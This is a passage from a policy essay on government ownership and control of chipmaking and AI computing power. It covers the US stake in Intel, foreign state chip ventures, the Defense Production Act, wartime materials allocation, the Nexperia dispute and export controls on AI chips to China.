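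The government has no seat on Intel's board. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where a vote would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares for the first year, and it can now sell them only in offerings spread widely among investors, which prevents it from selling a large block to a single buyer.

### How the warrant discourages a split

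Intel designs processors and also runs fabs. Some investors and former directors have wanted to separate the two, partly because other chip designers are reluctant to give their plans and money to a competitor. Intel's agreement with the Commerce Department makes a separation expensive because it gives the department the right, through a warrant, to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent.

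gain to the government = 240.5 million × (share price − $20)

At Intel's share price of $62.54 on December 1, 2026, the gain would be about $10.2 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear the loss, because the company would be selling new shares for less than a third of their value. The actual figure would be slightly lower because the new shares would reduce the price. A split would have to be worth around $10 billion to those shareholders for them to break even.

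The warrant is weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is when its owners would be most tempted to get rid of the fabs. In August 2025 the shares stood at about $25, and the same calculation gives only $1.2 billion. Below $20, the warrant deters nothing. It expires in August 2030, and Intel could sell 49 percent of the foundry without triggering it. It also doesn't require Intel to invest in the fabs, so the company could keep a majority of the business and let it shrink.

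A veto can block a company's decision outright, whereas Intel's managers could still split their company if they thought it worth the cost. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government took a "golden share", which carries special rights out of proportion to its price. Fortune (2025) cites this share as a parallel to the Intel plan. It lets the president block plant closures and transfers of production abroad. Within months U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois, reportedly after officials said they would use the veto.

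### Influence without a board seat

The passive terms of the government's 10% stake in Intel poorly describe the relationship between the two. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) explains how the deal came about, using board minutes and notes disclosed in a shareholder's lawsuit. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer then offered to exchange the grants for shares and told Intel that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers say the directors did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grant money. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the episode "straight-up coercion" in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret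 Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

Officials have stayed involved since. Tan travels to Washington about once a month and updates Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Intel's progress in finding customers, according to Zhang's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The disclosed terms gave Lutnick no say in share sales, but when Intel wanted to sell new shares in August 2026, Tan reportedly contacted him first and he approved, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*.

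The government also looked for customers for Intel's fabs. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) reports that Trump and Lutnick urged Apple to use the fabs in the same meetings where Apple was asking for relief from chip tariffs. Apple later agreed to have Intel make some of its chips, though it still expects TSMC to make most of them. Nvidia and SpaceX also signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

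The government's leverage over Apple came from the tariff, and it would have had that leverage without owning any Intel shares. The stake changes its motive, because the officials who set Apple's tariffs now also make money for the Treasury, at least on paper, when Apple moves an order from TSMC to Intel.

### Is the gain in money or in capacity?

At the December 1 price, the 433.3 million Intel shares the government agreed to buy were worth $27.1 billion, about three times the agreed price. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts their value at about $61 billion in June and $24 billion on November 6. These figures include shares that the government does not yet have. Intel released only about 24 million shares from escrow in the first nine months of 2026. With the shares issued at the start, the government has about 299 million, worth about $19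 billion, plus any that Intel released late in 2025.

The government wanted a foundry in the United States that other companies would use, and progress toward that has been modest despite Intel's higher share price. Intel's foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. But Intel (2026) also reports $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions. Most of those must be the foundry's sales to Intel's product groups, which leaves perhaps $0.4 billion from outside customers. The Ohio fabs, which Intel announced in 2022, will not open until 2030 or 2031, according to The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*.

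Intel's data-center processor division made a profit of $3.04 billion in the quarter, while its foundry lost $1.85 billion, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026). The foundry had lost $2.32 billion a year earlier, and the loss shrank partly because yields improved. Even so, Intel's shares could do well for years on processor sales, even if no other company ever uses its fabs.

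The two kinds of gain are linked in one way, because a higher share price lets Intel raise money for fabs by selling fewer shares. In August 2026 it raised $23 billion by selling about 242 million new shares at $95. At the $20.47 the government paid, it would have had to sell more than 1.1 billion. The shares have since lost a third of their value, but Intel keeps the money. It is unclear how much the government contributed to the higher price. Its support may have reassured customers and investors, but demand for data-center processors also soared, and Nvidia and SoftBank invested a combined $7 billion.

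### What happened to the old conditions

Lutnick defended the deal by arguing that taxpayers who help to rescue a company should share in its recovery. He called the original grants a giveaway and said that "America should get the benefit of the bargain", as quoted in AP's *Trump administration vying to own a big stake in Intel*. Intel also got its money when falling revenue had left it short of cash.

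But the grants had already entitled taxpayers to a share of the cash that each project earned above a set threshold. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 shows that the Commerce Department gave up that share in exchange for the stock. The department also freed Intel from having to meet project milestones and follow the program's workforce policies. Intel still may not spend CHIPS money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached."

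Warren's complaint overlooks the conditions that survived. Intel had also certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects, as much as the whole construction award, so the government was paying for work that Intel had begun. Her objection is stronger about the future. Under the old contract, the government would have earned a share of the profits only if the subsidized fabs did well. As a shareholder, it can profit from a decision to delay a fab if investors think the delay saves money. The government wants capacity, but it gave up terms that paid for capacity in exchange for shares that can gain value from any of Intel's profits.

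The new arrangement also has fewer legal safeguards. Richard Paisner, the shareholder behind the lawsuit, argues that the department had no authority to demand stock and wants a court to undo the deal. The government says the CHIPS Act gives the secretary discretion over terms. Only one of the four federal agencies that now hold company stakes has clear authority from Congress to do so, according to a Fortune report described in Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, and no agency keeps a full list of the stakes. By contrast, a special inspector general oversaw the government's holdings after the 2008 financial crisis.

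### Taiwan's stake in a newcomer

Taiwan's government took a much larger share of TSMC when it helped found the company in 1987, putting up about 48 percent of the capital through a state development fund. The Dutch electronics company Philips took about 28 percent, and Taiwanese businesses took the rest, several of them after persuasion by officials. Morris Chang, TSMC's first chairman, was then running the public research institute that provided the company's engineers, manufacturing process and first fab.

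Taiwan's government bore nearly half the risk of TSMC but left decisions about customers to the company's managers, and most of those customers were foreign. TSMC listed its shares in Taipei in 1994 and in New York in 1997, which let the government sell its stake gradually without having to find a single rich buyer. The government now owns about 6 percent of the company and has one seat on the board.

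TSMC's rise from state-backed company to world leader offers only limited support for the Intel deal. Taiwan put its money into a newcomer with a new business model, and the research institute supplied the know-how. TSMC's first process was about two generations behind the best, but it found buyers because many chips did not need the best. A company that enters today to make accelerators has to start close to the leading edge.

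### Japan's veto over Rapidus

Japan is attempting this with Rapidus, a start-up developing 2-nanometer chips. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen. By 2025 the government had promised about 1.7 trillion yen in subsidies, more than 200 times as much. It then began buying shares through a public agency, starting with 100 billion yen, and took a golden share that lets it veto major decisions, such as a transfer of control to an unfriendly owner. Other private investors put in more than 160 billion yen in early 2026.

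The state would bear most of the losses if Rapidus failed, although private companies formally own most of it. The veto guards against a sale of the technology, but it doesn't help Rapidus achieve a good yield or find customers, both of which it needs far more urgently than protection from a takeover. The government hopes to exit by selling its ordinary shares after Rapidus goes public, which the company plans to do around 2031.

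### China's chip funds

China has spent more through investment funds than any other country. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is about 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion, not counting the many funds set up by provinces and cities. The fund usually buys minority stakes alongside local governments and private investors, and sells some of them after the companies list on a stock exchange.

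The fund's best results are companies that sell real products. SMIC is now the world's third-largest foundry, behind TSMC and Samsung. Yangtze Memory, founded in 2016, became a serious competitor in flash memory, the kind that phones use for storage. The toolmakers Naura and AMEC supply much of the equipment that Chinese fabs once imported. American export controls probably contributed to the toolmakers' success along with the fund, because Chinese fabs that could not buy the best foreign machines had to try local ones.

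The failures were expensive too. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, promised an advanced fab costing 128 billion yuan, relying mostly on local government money, and collapsed in 2020 without making a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought or built several chip companies, defaulted on its bonds the same year. One of those companies, Yangtze Memory, survived its parent's bankruptcy.

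In 2022 Chinese investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who ran the national fund, along with several executives of the company that managed its investments. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, a suspended death sentence for corruption. These cases show that the people who handed out the money had little supervision, but not that the money was wasted overall. A fund that backs dozens of companies can lose money on most of them and still leave the country with a foundry and a memory maker, if the government is willing to pay that much. Private investors would judge the same record by its returns and might well call it a failure.

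### Abu Dhabi's foundry

The government of Abu Dhabi owns most of GlobalFoundries, but the company's main fabs are elsewhere. In 2009 AMD could no longer afford to both design processors and keep its factories current, so it split off the factories into a new company, with most of the money coming from an Abu Dhabi government fund. The fund, now part of Mubadala, later bought a Singaporean foundry and merged it into GlobalFoundries. Mubadala took GlobalFoundries public in 2021 but still owned about four-fifths of it in 2025.

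Abu Dhabi's money turned a captive factory into an independent foundry, a separation of the kind Intel's warrant discourages. It did not keep GlobalFoundries at the leading edge, because Mubadala wants a return and by 2018 the next process looked like a poor investment. Most of the company's wafers come from plants in the United States, Germany and Singapore. If the Emirates needed chips in a crisis, Mubadala could appoint directors, but the governments of those three countries could stop the wafers from leaving. A state that wants security of supply therefore gains much less from owning shares in a fab than from having the fab on its own soil.

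### Government plants with private operators

No government now owns a leading-edge fab and hires a company to run it. The nearest American example is a small fab that the National Security Agency built at Fort Meade, Maryland, around 1990, which National Semiconductor operated. The fab gave the agency complete control over who saw its designs. But keeping it up to date cost too much for so few chips, which is partly why the Pentagon turned to IBM under the Trusted Foundry Program.

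An idle fab soon loses its engineers, so a government that owned one would have to find commercial orders or pay for a great deal of unused capacity. Government ownership suits computers better, because a government can have enough work of its own to use a computer's full capacity.

### Who owns the data centers?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI systems that came into use between 2019 and 2025. Companies' share of the systems' combined computing power rose from about 40 percent to about 80 percent, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. This happened because companies built much faster, not because public systems shrank. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the data and China about 15 percent.

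The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Public laboratories usually publish what they own, while companies often don't, so the private share is probably higher than the data show. Secret military systems would raise the public share, but they would have to be very large to change the overall result.

The gap at the top has widened since. The most powerful government system that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which a contractor runs for the Energy Department. It has about 44,000 accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In March 2025 that was 22 percent of the power of xAI's Colossus, then the largest private system. By the end of the year the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus were equal to some 470,000 H100s, so El Capitan was down to about a tenth of the size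 of that one site. (El Capitan's main work is simulating nuclear weapons, which needs more precise arithmetic, and there it compares far better.)

In October 2025, the Energy Department announced a larger system, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Each GPU is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the system would have more than five times the computing power of El Capitan and about half that of the Indiana campus. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project, so even the government's largest planned AI machine depends partly on private companies.

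In a crisis, the American government would have enough computing power within its borders but too few available machines. Cloud companies have promised most of their capacity to customers under contracts that run for years, so an urgent military job would displace someone's work. Secret data would also need isolated networks and staff with security clearances. Amazon and Microsoft already run such data centers for American agencies, but these are a small part of the companies' total, and converting an ordinary data center takes time.

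A government's reserve of accelerators would soon be out of date, so the government could instead pay cloud companies in advance for the right to take over a set number of machines in an emergency, much as electric utilities pay factories to switch off when power is short. The cloud companies would keep the machines current and earn money from them in the meantime. But unless the government ran regular drills, it would find out only in an emergency whether the arrangement worked.

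Most other countries have a more basic problem. If American companies own the data centers a country uses, and some of those are abroad, its government may have neither physical control of the machines nor legal power over their owners. Public ownership makes more sense for such a country than for the United States, even at a higher price, as long as the machines are inside its borders. The country would still depend on foreign suppliers for the next generation of chips.

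### Which arrangements let a rival in?

Private ownership without state help favors the incumbent in leading-edge chips. TSMC can pay for each new process out of its profits, while a challenger has to ask investors to accept years of losses. State money can support a challenger through those years under any of the other ownership arrangements, and who receives the money matters more than its legal form. Taiwan put state money into a new company in 1987, and Japan is doing the same now. China's funds backed many companies at once, which helped several enter the industry but also let swindlers in.

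A golden share tends to protect the incumbent because it blocks takeovers and closures that might free engineers and equipment for someone else. Government ownership of plants offers the best chance to create a competitor because the government can choose the buyer, as it did when it sold the aluminum plants to Reynolds and Kaiser. Selling a leading-edge fab is unlikely to create a competitor unless the buyer already knows how to run one.

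The government's stake in Intel strengthens an incumbent within the United States, because any new American foundry would face a competitor whose largest shareholder also sets the tariffs. In the world market, though, Intel's foundry is a small challenger to TSMC, and the government's help in finding customers could give it the experience it lacks. The warrant makes it harder to win those customers, because it keeps the fabs under a company that competes with many of them. The government could have asked Intel to reserve part of its new capacity for outside designers, as the Korean War contracts required aluminum producers to do for independent fabricators. The terms Intel disclosed include no such requirement.

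## What can a government command without owning anything?

Under the Korean War contracts, the US government had first claim on aluminum from smelters it did not own. With the right laws, it can get much the same result without the company's agreement. It can order a company to fill a defense contract before its other work (a priority). If there still isn't enough for everyone, it can decide how much each user gets (an allocation). Some countries also have emergency laws that let a minister overrule a company's managers.

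A government that pays for a factory can also write conditions into the grant, though they bind only the companies that accept it. Companies that took money under the CHIPS Act had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and to repay the money if they did. The European Union's chip law goes further and can require fabs that accept certain kinds of public support to take priority orders during an officially declared shortage.

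The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It originally let the president requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not, without authority from Congress, seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The act now mostly lets the president put defense orders first, allocate materials, and pay companies to expand.

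### How a rated order works

Suppose that the Pentagon wants accelerators for a secure data center and Nvidia has promised its output to other customers. The Pentagon can place a rated order, which goes through these steps:

1. The contracting officer marks the contract with a rating, a delivery date and a statement that the order is for national defense. Most orders get the rating DO. The higher rating, DX, is for a few programs that the defense secretary has put first.
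2. The seller has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must normally accept if it sells the product. It can refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, and if it cannot meet the date it has to offer the earliest one it can.
3. The seller rearranges its schedule. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before everything else.
4. The seller puts the same rating on the orders it places for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

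The seller may not charge more for a rated order than it would charge anyone else. If the rated order makes it deliver late to another customer, it is not liable for damages. A company that willfully disobeys risks a $10,000 fine, and the person responsible risks a year in prison.

The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and most cause little trouble because they are small compared with what the seller makes. If a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month gets a rated order for 500, its other customers wait less than a day longer. But if it has rated orders for 25,000 wafers in a month, the ratings can't determine which buyers go short, so someone has to allocate the wafers.

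To use the allocation power, the president must formally find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without "appreciable hardship" in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have seldom used the power since the Korean War. In April 2020 the government used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

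A rated order binds Nvidia because it is an American company. An order for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have been only about 3 percent of those it had shipped outside China by October 2025, so the government could equip a very large data center without any new law. But Nvidia can't force TSMC to honor the rating in Taiwan, so the order gives the government priority for the chips Nvidia receives without increasing their supply.

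### From chip subsidies to AI developers

Chips routinely get priority as parts of rated weapons, but the Act's more visible role in the chip industry has been to subsidize what the market neglected. In the 1990s the Pentagon used it to support American makers of gallium arsenide wafers, which are used in radar and radio chips. In 2023 President Biden opened it to makers of circuit boards and advanced packaging, with about $50 million to spend. Some of these subsidies need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million, an amount that would cover a quarter of 1 percent of a $20 billion fab. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, but the Congressional Research Service lists the main items as chemicals, raw materials and missiles.

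Officials have also used the Act to get information. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories and orders, and hinted that it would compel those who did not answer. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that relied on the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump canceled the order in January 2025.

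In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop these exclusions, the Pentagon instead labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The company had pointed out that threatening both measures was contradictory, since the label implied that Claude was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was indispensable.

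The dispute left open how far the Act reaches. A rated order could very probably put the Pentagon first in line for a service that Anthropic already sells. It is much less clear that such an order could make the company drop terms it applies to everyone, because the rules let a seller insist on its regular terms. An order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks would look even more like a demand for a new product. But the Act also lets the president do what he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and courts tend to defer to presidents on defense.

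Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. A recent case gives him some support. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act's money to raise output of gasoline and diesel, to try to lower prices at the pump (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

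Most of the Act is also about to expire. Its powers lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though existing ones continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended the Act twice, the second time to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for the stopgap budget that Trump signed in September, moves the expiry date to December 11. The White House wants another stopgap, to run until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), but it will extend the Act only if Congress includes a clause to do so.

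A few provisions never expire. One lets companies make joint plans with the government, and the administration used it in June to bring arms makers together over munitions shortages.

A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 would renew the Act until 2031, but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would be looser than it sounds, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

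### Did the Controlled Materials Plan end the wartime shortages?

During the Second World War, the United States gave too many orders priority. Officials sorted contracts into classes A, B and C, with ten levels in each. No official wanted the blame for a late delivery, so almost everything got the top rating, A-1. In November 1941 they split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they had to add higher ones. In 1942 officials tried another scheme, in which they asked manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks so that Washington could decide what each could buy, but Washington did not have the staff to run it.

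The Controlled Materials Plan was simpler and covered only steel, copper and aluminum. The War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, announced it in November 1942, tried it out from April 1943 and made it compulsory that July. Each quarter, seven government agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, told the board how much they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed parts on to subcontractors. Each order carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration coupon and allowed a mill to fill the order. Cheating was punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, the same penalty as for disobeying a rated order today.

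These are the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| | Expected supply | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper, without alloys (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Most historians have rated the plan very highly. In 1951 the journalist Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and noted that munitions production rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, are more restrained but credit it with resolving most materials problems by the end of 1943.

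Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, checked this against monthly figures and found that the plan came too late, since munitions production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests showed that growth in output of most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the trial began.

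The metals were no longer very scarce by then either. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, and both then fell because orders fell. The last column of the table also shows that agencies passed on less metal than they had received. They are unlikely to have left coupons unused if their contractors had been desperate for metal.

The plan may still have reduced waste, for example by discouraging companies from hoarding steel. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for such an effect in cargo shipbuilding, which used a lot of steel. Output per hour of work rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later, so the plan cannot have added more than that. Most of the gain probably came from building the same ship many times. In aircraft production, the plan was not fully in force at first, because the office that distributed aluminum parts overstated its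 needs and did not cut its schedules when it received less.

They make a convincing case that the plan did not cause the surge in production, but a weaker case against a modest benefit. In their regressions, the estimated effect on most kinds of munitions is positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They attribute the surge to the time it takes to build and staff a factory, and to generous contracts that set off something like a gold rush. The history of aluminum fits this explanation, since Alcoa expanded quickly once the government paid for the plants.

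A similar plan for accelerators would be easier to run in one respect, because officials would deal with a few chip designers and cloud companies rather than thousands of manufacturers. Their allocation decisions would also matter more, because new supply takes longer to arrive. Steel mills could already meet nearly all the demand when the wartime plan began. If accelerator imports stopped, the government would be dividing a nearly fixed stock until new fabs opened.

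### Nexperia: who controls a company's plants?

The War Production Board could enforce its allotments because the mills were in the United States. In 2025 the Dutch government tried to control a chipmaker with plants in several countries.

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned it since 2019. Nexperia processes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but then sends about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging and testing, mainly at its plant in Dongguan.

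On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. The order left ownership unchanged but let the minister block or reverse important decisions for a year, such as moving equipment abroad or dismissing executives, while normal production continued.

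The next day, some of Nexperia's executives went to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court for company disputes. It suspended Zhang and soon afterwards put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. According to the court's ruling, Zhang had made Nexperia order about $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai fab he owned, when it needed no more than $80 million. The court also noted that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia was to escape US trade restrictions.

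On October 4 China banned Nexperia's plant in Dongguan and its subcontractors from exporting finished products. Managers in China told their staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Late that month the head office stopped sending wafers to the plant, saying it had not paid for them. Each side could now stop production, and neither could easily make the finished product alone.

Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and the parts maker Bosch put some German workers on shorter hours. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it, which can take months. The crisis eased after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October and China began to exempt exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

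The court's measures stayed in force because they did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the court found good reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly run. It ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended in the meantime. The European and Chinese parts of the company were still in dispute, and Honda had stopped some of its production lines in Japan and China around the New Year because it was short of chips.

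The Dutch intervention achieved part of its purpose. Zhang lost control of the European fabs, and the company's technology there was better protected than before. But the law gave the minister power only over people and property within reach of Dutch courts, which did not include the last step of production. Karremans also seems to have underestimated how quickly China would respond. A US government order to TSMC's American subsidiary would be similarly limited for any chips that go to Taiwan for packaging, although Taiwan's government would have far more reason to cooperate than China's did.

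### Does concentration make compute easier to govern?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim, argues that governments can regulate AI more easily through its hardware than through its data or algorithms, because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A data center that trains a leading model needs thousands of accelerators and as much power as a town, which is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing they could do. Because so few companies make the chips, a government can learn where most of them go by questioning a handful of sellers.

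Sastry and his co-authors suggest that with that knowledge, governments could require reports on large training runs, give more computing power to useful research, and deny it to developers who break the rules. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, officials similarly controlled metal at the mill because they could not inspect every workshop that made tank parts.

One objection is that governments may abuse this power. A government that can withhold compute from a reckless developer can also withhold it from a critic or a commercial rival of its friends. Sastry and his co-authors acknowledge this risk and recommend restricting controls to the largest systems, protecting users' privacy and reviewing the rules regularly. These limits are sensible, but they work only if the government respects them. The power to give orders priority was meant for shortages, but the government threatened to use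 it against Anthropic over the terms on which the company would sell to the military.

Concentration also helps a government only if the chokepoint is within its reach. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that the most concentrated layers of the supply chain are in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of American antitrust law. Rated orders cannot reach those layers either. Washington can use export licenses to restrict where many foreign-made chips go, because the chips depend on American designs and tools, but it cannot use a license to make a foreign fab produce anything.

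The third objection is that capacity may spread, or matter less, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched the performance of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to train even larger models, so whoever has the most compute stays ahead. This is a good answer to the question of who will build the most capable systems, but a poor one for a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of people's hands. Once the cost of reaching that ability has fallen to a tenth, many more groups can afford it, even if the leaders stay ahead.

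### Resilience against control

A supply chain with few suppliers is easier to control and easier to break. Suppose that each supplier has a 10 percent chance of being cut off in a given year, that these chances are independent, and that any one supplier could meet essential needs. Suppose also that controlling who gets chips requires every supplier's government to cooperate, and that each has a 90 percent chance of doing so.

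| Suppliers | Chance of losing all supply | Chance that control works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |

The second supplier provides most of the gain in security, and each additional one makes control a little less likely to work. On these numbers, a country that worries about both would want at least two. But foundries on the same island could fail together, so resilience depends mostly on where the fabs are. Control depends more on how many governments have to agree, so a second foundry in a country hostile to both Taiwan and the United States would make control harder than two TSMC fabs would, one in Taiwan and one in Arizona.

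A government may also be able to get resilience from one layer of the supply chain and control from another. If allied countries built leading-edge fabs in several places, all of them would still need EUV machines from ASML, so governments could limit who makes advanced chips by limiting who gets the machines. The harm from losing ASML would also come slowly, because installed machines would keep printing chips as long as they had spare parts and service. But the United States would then depend on the Dutch government to decide who may buy the machines, and the two countries' interests do not always coincide.

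## Does cutting off supply end dependence or build a rival?

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a customer in China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the sale. Chinese fabs must use older machines, which slows them down. But the ban also helps Chinese toolmakers. Fabs that would once have ignored them now have no other supplier, and their orders pay for the toolmakers to gain the experience they lack.

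Any embargo on a product that is hard to make both slows the target and helps its local producers. The slowdown depends mostly on how hard the product is to replace, while the benefit to local producers depends on the size of the home market and how long the embargo lasts.

Suppose a domestic accelerator costs three times as much as a foreign one for the same work, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts its cost by 20 percent, the average Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. The domestic maker needs almost five doublings to match today's foreign price, which takes five years if a protected market allows one doubling a year. If the foreign leader's costs also fall by 10 percent a year, the domestic maker needs more than nine years to catch up, and if they fall by 20 percent a year, it never catches up. At the 10 percent rate, an embargo that ended after three years would leave the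 domestic chip about twice as expensive as the foreign one, and most customers would go back to the foreign supplier.

This calculation assumes that the domestic chipmaker can get the machines it needs to expand. A ban on chips alone gives local chipmakers a captive market, but a ban on chipmaking tools makes it hard for them to supply that market. Selling chips while withholding the tools helps a local rival least, though it gives the country's AI developers more computing power right away.

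### Four years of controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just under the limits, so a year later the Commerce Department changed its test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the department stopped measuring how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and began measuring its computing power per unit of area. The 2023 rules also covered more kinds of chipmaking tools, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, and required licenses for sales to over 40 countries through which chips might reach China.

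The Trump administration has changed its mind several times about Nvidia's less advanced chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and three months later it allowed them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

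In December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200, a much faster chip. The rule that followed in January capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half the number of H200s it sold to American customers for domestic use, and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips therefore traveled from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on entry. The detour reportedly made Chinese officials suspect that someone might tamper with the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

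By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held off buying after guidance from Beijing. Small shipments had begun by September. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its revenue. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, without explaining why.

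The day before, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting time in other countries on Nvidia's best chips, which the controls barred them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if a data center anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, less than a six-hundredth of the computing power at Amazon's Indiana campus. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

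### What China can make for itself

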